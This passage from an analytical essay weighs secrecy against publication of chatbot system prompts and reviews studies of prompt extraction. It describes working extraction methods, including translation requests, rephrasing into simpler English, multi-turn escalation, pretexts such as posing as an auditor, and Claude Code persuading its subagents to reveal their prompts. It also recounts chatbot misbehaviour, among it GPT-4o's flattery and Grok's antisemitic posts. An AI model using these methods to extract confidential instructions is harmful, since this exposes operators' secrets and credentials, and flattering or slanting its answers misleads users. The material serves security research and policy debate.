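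Hiding a rule protects very little if an attacker can override it without having read it. If the model always obeyed its rules, reading them would only help an attacker look for gaps. Secrecy could matter most between these extremes, when the model usually obeys and the attacker has to search for a message that works.

### Could the prompt be the key?

Kerckhoffs allowed his system one secret, the key. An advocate of secrecy could reply that the prompt is the key. On this view, the model is the public mechanism, since anyone can rent it, and the prompt is the confidential part that makes the product the company's own.

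For its secrecy to provide security, a system prompt would need the properties that make a key useful. A key is hard to guess, easy to replace, and different for each user, and the system uses it only inside a protected computation.

A system prompt is easier to guess than an encryption key. A modern key often consists of 128 random bits, which gives about 3.4 × 10³⁸ possibilities. With a good cipher, a guess that is wrong by one bit is as useless as any other wrong guess, so an attacker can't work towards the key gradually. But a prompt is ordinary prose on a predictable subject, and an attacker can guess it piece by piece. Suppose a chatbot may or may not have each of 20 rules. There are about a million possible combinations, but an attacker who can test each rule with its own question needs only 20 questions. The attacker doesn't need the exact words either, because a paraphrase of a refund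 policy is just as informative as the original.

The chip in a bank card uses its key to answer a challenge from the payment terminal. The key never leaves the chip, and cryptographers designed the calculation so that nobody can feasibly work back from the answer to the key. A system prompt, by contrast, is in the same input as the user's messages, and the developer wants it to affect what the user sees. Anyone can notice, for example, that a chatbot keeps its answers under 80 words. Encrypting the prompt in storage doesn't prevent this, because the application has to decrypt it before an ordinary model can process it.

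**Keys are easy to replace.** A new key has no connection with the old one, so a thief with the old one must start again. An operator can rewrite a prompt just as quickly, but rewording it would not change the shop's $50 refund threshold. Whoever extracted the old prompt can also try the same method on the new one.

A chatbot's users mostly share one system prompt, so any of them can expose it for everybody. If every bank card has its own key, a thief who obtains one key can misuse only one card. A developer could vary the prompt's wording for each user, or add personal details as Snapchat did, but she can't give every customer a different refund policy without treating some unfairly.

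The prompt as a whole therefore makes a poor key, though some items in it come closer to being good ones. An API key is random, and its owner can revoke it quickly and could issue a separate one to each customer. Its only weakness is that it is in the model's input, so moving it out solves the problem. A fraud threshold is harder to keep secret, because the shop reveals something about it with every claim it approves or rejects.

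The shop could instead add a secret that does work like a key by having its server pick one in five small refund claims at random for a thorough check. It could publish both the $50 threshold and the one-in-five rate, because a cheat still wouldn't know whether the server would pick his claim. If a false claim earns him $49 and getting caught costs him C, cheating loses money on average when 0.2C is greater than 0.8 × $49, that is, when C is more than $196.

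This works if the checks are reliable and customers have something to lose, such as a long-standing account. Someone with a throwaway account may have almost nothing to lose, so the shop might still want to keep its threshold secret.

### What delay is worth

Assuming that attackers know the prompt can easily lead developers to make no effort to hide it, which is roughly Willison's position. But if the model recites its instructions to anyone who asks, developers may lose some of their chance to notice an attacker while he is still practising. David C recommends watching for failed tool calls to catch attackers at this stage, and NIST notes that releasing less information to the public may make attacks harder.

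Keeping a system prompt secret may delay attackers, but a developer shouldn't rely on that delay because she can't tell when it has ended. An attacker who gets the prompt has no reason to announce it, and if he pieced it together from ordinary questions, her logs may show nothing unusual. She therefore can't justify postponing a repair on the grounds that the prompt is secret, because it may already have leaked.

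A developer can check whether she relies on secrecy by imagining that her full system prompt appears online tonight. If she would have to shut down the application or cancel a password, she relies on it. If she would only be annoyed and perhaps reword a few lines, she benefits only from delaying when others read the prompt. She can then keep hiding it, as long as this takes little effort and doesn't make the model worse at its job.

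### The cost of false confidence

Secrecy is dangerous mainly because it makes other protection seem unnecessary. SecureFlag describes a customer-support chatbot whose prompt sends users with the tier ID GOLD_42A to a premium service and everyone else to the standard one. A developer who believes outsiders will never see this ID may not check that the person using it is a gold customer. The ID then works as a password shared by all gold customers, and an attacker who extracts the prompt can pose as one of them. If the application looked up each customer's tier in their account, the leaked ID alone would not get an attacker premium service.

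SecureFlag rates a system prompt leak as informational if the prompt contains no secrets or security rules, and as critical if the application relies on the prompt's secrecy to enforce permissions. A leak is therefore more harmful to developers who rely more on secrecy.

Overconfidence can also weaken testing. A team that believes attackers won't have the prompt may not give it to testers, who may then miss attacks that depend on knowing a tool's name or the exact wording of a rule. MITRE, an American non-profit that maintains a catalogue of software weaknesses, warns that relying on obscurity can create further weaknesses once an attacker reverse engineers the mechanism. Giving testers the prompt lets the team find some of those weaknesses before attackers do.

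The risk of relying on a secret prompt can grow as an application changes. David C recalls that by about 2010 SQL databases had become a core part of many websites, yet few of those sites had dealt with SQL injection, and better defaults came only after a decade of breaches. He fears that companies now adding generative AI to most applications will repeat the pattern. A shop might launch a chatbot that only gives opening hours, and later connect it to orders, refunds and customer accounts. The prompt's secrecy, which made no difference to anyone's safety at first, could then be all that stops a stranger from issuing refunds, even though nobody at the shop decided to rely on it.

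## The case for publishing them

Advocates of publishing system prompts argue that people who rely on a chatbot's answers have an interest in knowing which instructions shaped those answers. A developer who already assumes that attackers can read her prompt loses little by publishing it, and this argument gives her a reason to. Someone who accepts the argument but also thinks that hiding a prompt slows attackers down a little has to weigh users' interest in knowing the instructions against that protection.

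That interest is stronger for some applications than for others. A shop's customers lose little by not knowing that its chatbot has to sound cheerful. But when millions of people ask the same chatbot about elections, wars or medicine, one sentence in its prompt can tilt all the answers in the same direction.

Anthropic suspended access to two of its models from 12 June to 1 July 2026 to comply with American export controls. Willison's *55 posts tagged “system-prompts”* quotes the prompt for Claude Opus 5, which tells the model to confirm the suspension if asked, to treat the controls like any other political topic, and to link to Anthropic's statement. These instructions seem reasonable, but Anthropic had a stake in the matter, and readers who can see them can judge whether they are fair.

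### Instructions that change overnight

A company can change how its model behaves by retraining it, which is slow and expensive, or by editing the system prompt. *Who Controls the Conversation?* (Neumann, Pi and Singh, 2026) points out that an edit can take effect at once. When OpenAI's GPT-4o became too flattering, the company changed the system prompt to reduce the problem quickly. Anthropic's prompts for Claude at first allowed fiction with sexual or violent themes, within limits, but some months later ruled out graphic versions.

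The newsletter *Explaining System Prompts* calls short corrections of this kind "hot fixes". An analysis from the technical publisher O'Reilly found that all the hot fixes in the prompt for Claude 3.7 were gone from the prompt for Claude 4. The new model still avoided at least one of the old mistakes, miscounting the Rs in "strawberry", presumably because Anthropic had fixed the problem in training. A prompt is therefore a fairly good record of a company's current worries. Willison (2025), in *Highlights from the Claude 4 system prompt*, compares prompts to warning signs, which usually mean that somebody once did the thing they forbid.

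When system prompts are secret, users see only their effects. Neumann and colleagues warn that people may attribute a chatbot's behaviour to the model when it comes from the prompt. If a chatbot becomes evasive about a politician, users can't tell whether it learned this from its training data or whether someone at the company recently added a sentence to the prompt.

Publishing prompts would help more people than publishing most other technical information about a model. Few people could learn anything from a file of model weights, but a teacher or a lawyer can read an instruction in English and object to it.

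### Bias the user can't see

Neumann and colleagues analysed the topics of real system prompts and then surveyed 109 people. According to their institute's summary, RC Trust's *Understanding the secret commands behind AI* (2026), the analysis covered 1,309 prompts, and 89% of participants wanted more transparency about system prompts while 79% wanted some control over them. The sample is small. Saying you would like more transparency also takes little effort, so the survey is better evidence that people dislike hidden instructions than that they would read published ones.

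Research on bias gives a more concrete reason to care. *Position is Power*, an earlier paper by Neumann and other co-authors, compared how models treat demographic information about a user when it is in the system prompt and when it is in the user's message. Neumann and colleagues later cited it as evidence that a system prompt can introduce bias by giving the model information about the user.

The prompt for Snapchat's My AI included the user's town. A user who mentions her town in a question can check whether it affects the answer by asking again without it. She can't do this if she doesn't know that the model has the information. If Snapchat published the template, with a blank where the town goes, she would at least know that her town might be affecting the answers.

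Several companies may add instructions to the same conversation, such as the one that trained the model and the one that deploys it, so publishing one set doesn't tell the user about the rest.

### What the companies publish

In November 2025, the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator System Prompt Transparency* found that only two of eight AI companies, Anthropic and xAI, published the system prompts of their main chatbots. OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, DeepSeek, Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud did not.

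On 26 August 2024, Anthropic announced a policy of publishing its system prompts, according to ITPro's *Anthropic wants to demystify the inner workings of its Claude AI models*. It publishes the prompts for Claude's website and apps and keeps dated old versions online, so readers can trace changes. Willison (2026), in *Claude's new system prompt really doesn't want to reproduce song lyrics*, compared the prompts for Claude Fable 5 and Fable 5.1 and found a long new section on copyright. Two music publishers had sued Anthropic a few days earlier, and he doubts the timing was a coincidence.

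Most users will never make such a comparison, but they don't all have to. Willison runs a program that checks Anthropic's prompts every day and posts a summary of any changes. He uses an OpenAI model to write the summaries because he worries that Claude's prompt might affect how it describes them.

Anthropic publishes only some of the system prompts used with Claude. Its index, *System prompts*, covers one version of the core prompt for each current model, which the company uses in some chats with web search off. Anthropic doesn't publish the versions for chats with web search on. Its policy also doesn't cover Claude Code, its programming assistant, or the prompts that other businesses write for products built on Claude.

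The unpublished part of a prompt can be longer than the published part. *Explaining System Prompts* put Claude's full prompt in 2025 at more than 16,000 words, mostly about how to use tools, and Willison could read the tool instructions only through a leak. In September 2026 he noticed that Anthropic had removed the rules on when Claude may end an abusive conversation from the published prompt. When he asked Claude about them, its answer described the rules in detail and attributed them to a separate block that the application adds when the feature is on. A model's account of its own input isn't proof, but such specific rules could hardly have come from a published prompt that no longer mentions the feature.

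xAI publishes prompts for its Grok chatbot on GitHub, a site for sharing code. According to the Future of Life Institute, the collection covered Grok 3, Grok 4, the Grok account on X and a feature that explains posts. It also included the text that xAI adds when other developers use Grok through its API. Willison found signs in August 2025 that OpenAI does something similar with GPT-5, because the model knew the date although he hadn't supplied it. He said he would be much more comfortable with a hidden prompt if he knew exactly what was in it.

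The institute's list doesn't include Grok's personas. 404 Media's *Grok Exposes Underlying Prompts for Its AI Personas* reported that Grok's website was exposing the personas' prompts, including one with instructions to convince users that a secret global cabal controls the world. That prompt was of at least as much public interest as any other Grok prompt.

It is also unclear how well xAI has kept its collection up to date. In April 2026, Willison called Anthropic the only major AI lab that publishes the prompts for its chat products. That seems inconsistent with xAI's collection, unless he no longer considered it a reliable record.

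OpenAI publishes the instructions for Codex CLI, a programming assistant that runs on the user's computer, because it has made the program open source. The public files include some text that the program inserts later in a conversation, such as instructions to keep working towards a goal the user has set. OpenAI does not publish the prompt for ChatGPT. Anthropic does the opposite, publishing the prompts for its chat apps but not for Claude Code.

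### Grok in May and July 2025

xAI adopted its policy after one scandal and had another within two months, which makes Grok the main test of what publication achieves.

In May 2025 Grok began posting about "white genocide" in reply to people on X who had not asked about it. xAI blamed an "unauthorized" change to the system prompt and promised to publish its prompts, according to techyes' *xAI posts Grok’s behind-the-scenes prompts*, a copy of a report by The Verge. *Explaining System Prompts* describes the change as a botched hot fix by an xAI employee who meant to influence answers about South Africa. Outsiders noticed only because the edit worked so badly. If it had affected only the people who asked about South Africa, it might have kept slanting answers for months.

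The Future of Life Institute also lists an earlier unauthorised change that led to political censorship. Igor Babuschkin of xAI blamed that change on an employee who edited the prompt without asking anyone, and said the company deliberately left its prompts unprotected so that users could see what it was asking Grok to do.

In July Grok posted antisemitic remarks and called itself "MechaHitler". This time outsiders could read the published prompt. Willison found a line telling Grok not to shy away from politically incorrect claims if they were well substantiated, and guessed that it had caused the posts. xAI deleted the line on 9 July.

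A few days later, however, xAI blamed different instructions for the incident, including "you are not afraid to offend people who are politically correct". Willison could not find that sentence in the history of the published prompts. A careful reader relying on the public record had picked out the wrong line, or at least one that xAI didn't mainly blame.

xAI did publish its subsequent repairs. On 12 July, as Neumann and colleagues document, it added a milder line permitting politically incorrect answers. On 15 July it removed a line that allowed vulgarity, and told Grok to base its answers on independent analysis instead of the stated beliefs of Elon Musk, xAI or earlier versions of Grok. Users had caught Grok 4 searching for Musk's posts before it answered controversial questions. Another new instruction told Grok not to trust the web about its own identity, because a search for its surname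 had turned up the MechaHitler meme.

Willison concluded that xAI should update the public copy automatically whenever it deploys a new prompt. Employees who have to publish each edit by hand will sometimes forget, and one who makes an unauthorised edit has a reason not to publish it.

Even a complete record might not have explained what happened. Willison quotes the programmer Ian Bicking, who thought it naive to blame a system prompt, because a small edit would not push other companies' models into racism and Nazism. He thought Grok's training had made it easy to push. Readers can't tell from a prompt alone how the model will respond to the company's instructions.

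### The Washington Post and the goblins

In May 2026, Kevin Schaul of *The Washington Post* published *See the hidden rules behind AI. Then use them to rewrite this article.* The article let readers edit a system prompt and see how the answers changed.

Ásgeir Thor Johnson, an Icelandic hobbyist, persuaded the most popular chatbots to reveal their system prompts, according to *«Οδηγίες συστήματος»* on the Greek news site in.gr. The prompts ran from 2,300 to 27,000 words, and most of their rules concerned the chatbot's personality or the company's policies. ChatGPT was told not to use phrases such as "If you want". Grok's prompt didn't restrict sexual content for adults or offensive content, but it did include a rule against relying on Musk's opinions. Johnson said he sometimes realised that a model wasn't being entirely honest with him because it had been instructed to behave that way.

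The rule that got the most attention was in the prompt for Codex. Willison (2026) had quoted it on 28 April: "Never talk about goblins, gremlins, raccoons, trolls, ogres, pigeons", or other creatures, unless they are clearly relevant. Nobody had to extract this prompt because, as Gizmodo's *‘Never Talk About Goblins’* notes, OpenAI had posted it.

OpenAI then explained why its model had been mentioning goblins. As Slashdot's *OpenAI Codex System Prompt Includes Explicit Directive To 'Never Talk About Goblins'* (2026) summarises it, the company had accidentally rewarded metaphors about creatures while training the model to have a "Nerdy" personality, and the habit had spread to the model's other behaviour. OpenAI retired the personality, removed the reward and filtered the training data.

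The rule was harmless, but it gave outsiders a sign of a training fault that they could not have found by reading the model's weights. OpenAI might have explained the fault anyway, but it had more reason to once people were laughing at the rule.

### Rules that ask for disclosure

Governments have begun to ask companies for system prompts, though mainly for officials to read. In July 2025 President Trump signed an executive order on "woke AI" that covers the language models federal agencies buy. It requires ideological neutrality and says developers should not deliberately build partisan judgments into a model's answers unless the user asked for them or can readily find out about them. A vendor may meet the order's transparency requirement by disclosing the system prompt, specifications, evaluations or other relevant documents (Federal Register, 2025).

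The White House budget office put this into practice that December. Vought (2025), in *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles*, tells agencies to request four things from every vendor: an acceptable use policy, a summary document such as a model card, resources for users, and a way for users to report biased answers. System prompts are in a second tier, which an agency may request if it decides it needs more information, for example because the public will use the model. The second tier also covers prompts added by a vendor that sells another company's model, which matters because more than one company may have added instructions.

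Neumann and colleagues write of governments requiring vendors to disclose system prompts, which overstates the American rules, if those are the rules they mean. The memo still leaves each agency to decide whether it needs the prompt, although the Department of Energy (2026) has since made procurement policy under the memo mandatory throughout the department. The memo also expires in December 2027 unless the budget office extends it. Hickok (2026), in Lawfare, criticises it for letting vendors evaluate themselves and for weak scrutiny of existing contracts.

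The European Union's voluntary code of practice for AI models is more direct. Companies that sign its safety and security chapter agree to include the system prompt in a report on each model. The report goes to the EU's AI Office, however, so a company could satisfy both the European and the American rules without showing its users any of the prompt.

Confidential disclosure lets an official check a bank's fraud rules for discrimination without revealing the thresholds to fraudsters. But it doesn't help a voter who wants to know why a chatbot described a candidate as it did. She would have to trust a government that may have its own views on the candidate.

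### Copying and gaming

Rivals can copy a published prompt, and a company that publishes one can't then claim it as a trade secret. Anthropic and xAI publish theirs anyway, and xAI even licenses others to reuse them. Publishing may have helped Anthropic, since ITPro reports that experts saw the move as a way to get an edge over OpenAI. But both companies own the models their prompts run on, so they risk less than a start-up whose product is little more than a prompt.

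The public's interest in these prompts varies too. A start-up that turns meeting notes into emails has a lot to lose from publication, and its users would learn little of importance. A company whose chatbot answers a large share of a country's political questions usually has assets besides its prompt, and people have good reason to want to read that prompt. An obligation to publish could reasonably depend on how many people use an application and what they use it for.

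Gaming is a narrower problem. The shop with the $50 refund threshold could publish the rest of its prompt and mark where it removed the number. Customers would know that a threshold exists, but most of them probably assumed that already.

The case for publishing safety rules is harder to make, because people who read them learn exactly what they have to get around. Anthropic publishes many of its safety rules anyway, including one on what information Claude may give about illegal drugs. This shows that a company with a good deal to lose has accepted the risk, though not that publication is harmless.

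### Half a prompt

Publishing only part of a system prompt can mislead people who would otherwise have known they lacked the information. Willison's guess about Grok is one example, and song lyrics may be another. In May 2026, Johnson's copy of Claude's prompt already included a rule against reproducing any lyrics, even a single verse. Willison did not find the explicit ban in the published prompt until September. The rule had probably been in an unpublished block. If so, anyone relying on the official text would have dated the rule to the lawsuit, though it was months older.

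Readers can also mistake a prompt for all of a system's protection. In *What I learned reading Claude's system prompts*, Copes mentions commenters who noticed that Claude's earliest prompts contained fewer safety rules. He explains that those models also had safety checks outside the prompt, so a shorter list didn't necessarily mean the company was less careful.

Companies that publish only part of a system prompt should say what is missing. Anthropic partly does this by stating that chats with web search use other versions of the prompt. With little effort, it could also list the blocks it leaves out and the date of each change, even if it kept their contents private. Willison would then have known where the rules on ending conversations had gone without asking Claude.

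### Is the published text the one in use?

A company could publish one prompt and use another. Readers can partly test for this by checking whether the chatbot follows the published text. Willison tested Fable 5.1, whose prompt includes an example request for a birthday banner with a fast blue hedgehog. When he sent the same request, the reply followed the example almost word for word, including a skateboarding axolotl. This is good evidence that Anthropic uses that passage, but such tests can't rule out other, unpublished passages.

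Publishing a system prompt makes it harder to check reliably by extracting the chatbot's prompt and comparing the two texts, because a chatbot with web search can recite the published prompt whether or not it is the one in use. In July 2025 a user thought that Grok 4 Heavy, the most expensive version of Grok, was concealing its prompt. Another user then got it to produce one, but Willison pointed out that the model might have found the ordinary Grok 4's prompt on the web.

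Codex CLI runs on its users' own computers, so they can read its code and inspect what it sends to OpenAI, though not anything that OpenAI's servers add afterwards. If a chatbot runs entirely on a company's servers, only someone with access to those servers can check that the public prompt matches the deployed one. An auditor could do this, and confirm that the list of omissions is complete, without publishing anything further.

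## Can users extract a system prompt by asking the model?

Users have been getting chatbots to recite their system prompts since Liu did it with Bing in 2023, so asking sometimes works. A developer also needs to know how often it works on current models, how accurate the recovered text is and how many attempts it takes. Published success rates range from about 70% to 100%, but researchers defined success in very different ways.

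### Why asking can work

A language model is very good at copying, summarising and translating text in its input, which includes the system prompt. To keep the prompt confidential, the model has to recognise that a request concerns the prompt and then refuse a task it can do easily. *Just Ask* (Zheng, Wu and colleagues, 2026) borrows two explanations for why models fail to do this from earlier research on jailbreaks.

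One explanation is that the model has competing objectives. Developers train it both to be helpful and to follow the system prompt, so a user can make disclosure look helpful, for example by claiming to be an auditor with a deadline or by offering something in return.

Users may be able to extract a system prompt because a model can understand more kinds of request than it was trained to refuse. It may have learned to refuse a plain English request for its instructions but still comply when someone asks for them in another language or as a configuration file, because its training included few such requests.

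An attacker can also spread the request over several messages, starting with an innocent question and asking for slightly more each time. *Detecting and Mitigating Query-Based System Prompt Leakage Attacks* (2026) points out that this lets attackers study each reply and revise the next question, though a single direct message is sometimes enough.

An AI agent can also extract system prompts. Zheng and colleagues asked Anthropic's Claude Code for its own system prompt, and it disclosed the prompt immediately. Its subagents, which handle narrower jobs such as searching files, refused at first to disclose theirs, but Claude Code persuaded them after the researchers told it to try. The five prompts totaled 6,973 tokens.

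### How researchers score an extraction

The strictest test of an extraction is an exact match, which Zhang and colleagues count only if every sentence of the prompt appears word for word in the attacker's guess. They check each sentence separately because models often add an opening remark or number the lines. One wrong capital letter still makes the whole extraction a failure. For example, if a shop's prompt includes the sentence "Approve refunds below $50 without a photograph," a guess that begins that sentence with "approve" fails.

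Text overlap is more forgiving. Zhang and colleagues find the longest sequence of tokens that appears in the same order in the prompt p and the guess g, and count an approximate match if it covers at least 90% of the prompt:

|LCS(p, g)| / |p| ≥ 0.9

A guess at a 200-token prompt can therefore omit 20 tokens, possibly including the "$50", and still count as a match. A guess that contains the whole prompt and several invented rules also counts, because the formula does not penalize additions.

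A paraphrase does badly on both tests. "Refunds under fifty dollars don't need a photo" tells a cheat everything he wants to know, but it has few words in common with the original. Researchers therefore also use embedding similarity, in which a separate model converts each text into a list of numbers. Zheng and colleagues use lists of 3,072 numbers and calculate the cosine of the angle between them:

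sim(a, b) = (a · b) / (‖a‖ ‖b‖)

Texts with similar meanings score close to 1. But the score measures overall resemblance, so changing "$50" to "$500" in a long prompt would probably barely change it.

All three tests require the true prompt, which attackers usually don't have. They can only check whether different requests produce the same text. Matching text is some evidence that the prompt is real, as it was for the Bing prompt, but a model can also give the same wrong answer repeatedly.

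### The first systematic test

Before 2023, most evidence about prompt extraction was anecdotes and screenshots. Zhang and colleagues tested it on OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 and on nine versions of the open models Alpaca, Vicuna and Llama 2. They used 853 secret prompts, of which 500 were tasks written by a language model, 200 were opening messages from conversations that ChatGPT users had shared, and 153 were descriptions of roles such as a food critic.

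The researchers sent most models 105 requests per prompt, five they wrote themselves and 100 paraphrases by GPT-4. They used only the best 15 on GPT-4 to save money. Recovering a single prompt with the full set would have cost less than a dollar.

Averaged over the three sources, the share of approximate matches ranged from 68% for Alpaca-7B to 95% for the largest Llama 2 model, with GPT-4 at 86%. Exact matches were less common, at 63% for GPT-4 and 47% for GPT-3.5.

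These prompts were easier to extract than a typical commercial one because many were only a sentence or two long and none included an instruction to keep the text secret. But the researchers used a fixed list of requests, while a real attacker could adapt to the model's answers.

Their most useful contribution may be a way to tell real extractions from invented ones. They trained a small language model on 16,000 extractions whose true prompts they knew. It estimated how much of the real prompt a candidate text contained, based on that text and the texts that other requests had produced. When the estimate was above 90%, the candidate was a genuine match more than 90% of the time on every model they examined except Alpaca-7B, where it was a match about 80% of the time.

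Zhang and colleagues then asked commercial chatbots for their prompts in other languages and translated the answers back into English. This worked on Bing Chat even though its instructions told it not to discuss those instructions. For Claude 3 Sonnet, they could compare the result with a prompt that Anthropic had made public nine days earlier. The two were very similar, but the extracted prompt had one extra sentence and lacked three others, and these differences were the same in every language. The researchers suggest that Anthropic had changed the prompt in the meantime.

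That is plausible, but the three missing sentences covered contested opinions, stereotyping and controversial topics, so the model may also have been skipping the sensitive parts. The attempts would agree under either explanation, so their agreement doesn't show which is right.

### Forty-one models and a score of 100%

Zheng and colleagues tested newer models with JustAsk, a program in which an AI agent tries to extract system prompts. By their measure, it succeeded on all 41 commercial models they tried, with up to 20 attempts per model. The agent chose from 14 kinds of single request and 14 patterns for longer conversations, favouring those that had worked before and those it had tried less often.

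One request to reflect on their own guidelines was enough to extract the system prompt from 33 of the 41 models. The other eight, mostly OpenAI models, took longer conversations. The one with GPT-5.2-Codex took 11 turns.

The 100% success rate depends heavily on how success is defined. JustAsk repeats one kind of request, tries other kinds, and uses embeddings to measure how similar the answers are. An average similarity of 0.7 or higher counts as success. Zheng and colleagues chose this threshold after looking at the scores. They report that the success rate falls to 90% with a threshold of 0.75, 73% with 0.8, and 46% with 0.85.

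They also sorted the extractions by quality. Only one, from Grok, was verbatim (2%). Another 29% were strong semantic recoveries that included specific rules and priorities. The remaining 68% were weak and contained little more than a name and general statements about being helpful and avoiding harm. A developer who wanted to know whether a competitor could copy her prompt would probably count only the first two groups, or about 31%.

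Even some of those may not have been system prompts, because many of the 41 models may not have had one. Zheng and colleagues reached the models through OpenRouter, a service that gives programmers access to models from many companies. Programmers who use a model this way normally supply the system prompt themselves, and if they don't, there may be nothing to extract. Some companies do add text of their own. xAI's published prompts, for example, include the text it adds for outside developers. This may help explain why xAI's Grok was the only model to produce a prompt word for word.

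A model without a system prompt can still answer questions about its guidelines, because it learned in training how assistants describe themselves. Its answers would also tend to agree with each other. Zheng and colleagues illustrate their score with two answers that have a similarity of 0.891. Both say the assistant was made by Company Y, aims to be helpful and honest, and declines harmful requests. That description would fit almost any commercial chatbot if the company name were changed.

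Eleven of the 41 models named the wrong company as their developer, and six of those never named the right one. Zheng and colleagues attribute the errors to training data that included other models' output. This explanation is reasonable, and it suggests that those models' answers came from training rather than from a hidden prompt, since a prompt from the real developer would probably have included the right name.

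Zheng and colleagues acknowledge that consistency measures agreement, not accuracy. But in conversations where they knew the prompt, they found a correlation of 0.94 between consistency and true similarity, so consistency seems a good guide when there is a prompt to recover. They could test how misleading it is when there is no prompt by running JustAsk on models with a blank system prompt and counting how many still score above 0.7.

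### Checks against known prompts

The comparisons with known prompts are better evidence. JustAsk's version of the Grok 4.1 Fast prompt had a similarity of 0.89 to the text xAI publishes. Its version of a Claude Code subagent's prompt had a similarity of 0.94 to a copy others had recovered from the program's files. When the researchers planted their own prompts in four leading models, the average similarity was 0.72, and an instruction not to reveal the prompt lowered it only to 0.68.

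JustAsk did less well on five real products, averaging 0.703 with 15 attempts on each. Google's Gemini CLI scored 0.872, and the other four scored between 0.62 and 0.68. Gemini CLI and OpenAI's Codex CLI are open source, so anyone can look up their true prompts. Cursor, Perplexity and GitHub's Copilot CLI are closed, which makes their scores harder to interpret.

It is also hard to tell how much of a prompt someone has recovered from a similarity score of 0.67. The score would be easier to interpret if we knew the typical similarity between the prompts of two unrelated assistants. If that were 0.6, for instance, 0.67 would be unimpressive.

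JustAsk, the more sophisticated method, was not always much better than a plain request. In a test on Claude Sonnet 4 with a known prompt, an agent that simply asked scored 0.80 with either three or ten attempts, while JustAsk scored 0.76 with three and 0.89 with ten. Skill and persistence together improved the result, but an ordinary user could have come close by simply asking.

### A planted code

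In a study they call Nevan, Zoppi Serpa and colleagues avoided the problem of missing prompts by writing their own. They gave each model a short system prompt containing a random code of 16 letters and digits and an instruction never to reveal it. There are 62¹⁶ (about 4.8 × 10²⁸) possible codes, so a model that outputs the right one must have taken it from the prompt.

An AI agent steered by a researcher tried to get the code from 363 models available through OpenRouter. It succeeded with 296, or 82%. The researchers discarded another 17 as unusable, for example because they produced only audio. The remaining 50 had answered the agent without revealing the code by the time the campaign ended in October 2026.

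Most of the successes took a single message. Asking for a French translation of the instructions got the code from 116 models, even though the system prompt ruled out revealing it through translation. Asking for the instructions in simpler English worked on another 67. The agent tried French first and stopped testing each model once it revealed the code, so the higher count doesn't show that French is more effective than other languages.

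About half of the 50 holdouts were OpenAI models, including GPT-5, GPT-5.5 and the GPT-6 family. The holdouts also included Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, Opus 5 and Opus 5.5; Google's Gemini 3.6, 3.7 and 3.8 Flash; and xAI's Grok 4.6 and 4.7. Slightly older models from the same companies, such as Claude Opus 4.8, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Grok 4.5, were not among them.

This suggests that leading companies have recently got better at training models to protect a secret. In 2023, Zhang and colleagues found that prompts were, if anything, slightly easier to extract from more capable models. But newer models in the Nevan study weren't always safer. GPT-5 resisted extraction, but the later GPT-5.4 didn't. Hermes 3 405B, a fairly old open model, also resisted, while many newer models didn't. The study wasn't designed to find out why a model resisted.

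The 82% is an average across a catalogue that includes many small, old and specialised models, such as ones for romantic role play. A bank running its chatbot on one of the latest models from a large company should expect more resistance than this average suggests, and a hobbyist using a cheap open model should expect less.

### Why one capture is not a leak rate

The Nevan study counted a model as captured if it revealed the code once, whether that took one conversation or several hundred, so the 82% figure doesn't measure how often a typical model leaks its prompt. Zoppi Serpa and colleagues didn't repeat their attempts systematically, so they can't say how often a given request works on a given model.

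They are just as cautious about the models that did not reveal the code. Those results show only that the methods they tried didn't work, and an attacker with a better method might still succeed.

The secret was also unusual because the prompt didn't say what the code was for. A model might protect a customer's medical record or a database password more carefully than a meaningless string, and it might reveal ordinary instructions more readily than something it has been told to protect. Only an exact copy of the code counted as a leak, so a model could have described every other part of its prompt and still been recorded as keeping the secret.

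The study is therefore most relevant to credentials. A password is useless unless every character is right, and 296 models reproduced a string of that kind exactly for a stranger.

### Custom GPTs

Researchers have also tested large numbers of real applications, mostly custom GPTs. These are versions of ChatGPT that users customize with instructions, and sometimes files and tools, usually to share through OpenAI's store. OpenAI introduced them in November 2023. That same month, *Assessing Prompt Injection Risks in 200+ Custom GPTs* (2023) reported obtaining almost the entire prompt from most of the ones tested.

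Larger studies have produced similar results. *A Large-Scale Empirical Analysis of Custom GPTs' Vulnerabilities in the OpenAI Ecosystem* (Ogundoyin, Ikram and colleagues, 2025) examined 14,904 custom GPTs, those still available from a random 5% sample of a list of 349,000. It gives the share vulnerable to prompt leakage as 92.20% in the abstract and 92.90% in the introduction. *Privacy and Security Threat for OpenAI GPTs* (Wei, 2025) reports that more than 98.8% of 10,000 custom GPTs leaked their prompts in response to at least one request, and that longer conversations extracted the prompts from half of the rest.

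In *An Empirical Study on the Security Vulnerabilities of GPTs*, Wu, Wu and Zheng (2025) attacked the most popular custom GPTs in the store and succeeded more than 80% of the time, even though popular GPTs might be expected to have more careful makers.

These results are more realistic than those from a bare model, because every custom GPT has instructions that its maker wrote. But the researchers usually couldn't compare what they extracted with the original, and many makers had presumably never tried to hide anything. Wei's result for custom GPTs with some defence is therefore more relevant to someone who wants secrecy. Basic attacks still worked on 77.5% of those.

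Custom GPTs all run on OpenAI's models, and most are made by amateurs, who can't add their own filters or monitoring. Their leak rates are therefore weak evidence of how well a bank with a security team could protect its prompt. Many of the 14,904 GPTs in the sample also date from the store's first three months, although their makers may have edited them since.

### How many attempts it takes

A low leak rate offers less protection than it appears to, because an attacker can keep trying. If each attempt succeeds with probability p and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in n attempts is:

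1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If each attempt has a 2% chance of extracting the prompt, an attacker has about an 87% chance of succeeding within 100 attempts, and the chance passes 50% at the 35th. Reducing the chance per attempt to 0.1% lowers one person's chance of succeeding within 100 attempts to about 10%. This protects much less against the public, because if ten people made 100 attempts each, there would be about a 63% chance that at least one would succeed, and that person could post the prompt for everyone else.

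Real attempts aren't independent, so the formula can underestimate or overestimate an attacker's chances. An attacker who learns from each refusal may do better than it predicts. But the 2% might also be an average over different requests, where two in every hundred always work and the rest never do. In that case, repeating a failed request 100 times wouldn't help.

The last stage of the Nevan study tests this arithmetic. After extracting the easier models' prompts, the agent held about 2,700 more conversations with the hardest models, using everything from invented languages to fake error logs. A 2% chance of success per conversation would have produced about 54 captures, but there was only one. For the best current models, a realistic chance per attempt may be well below 1%, at least against an attacker of that skill.

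A chatbot with millions of users would still face many more than 2,700 attempts. Some users would think of requests the agent didn't, and any request that works will spread quickly.

### Collections of leaked prompts

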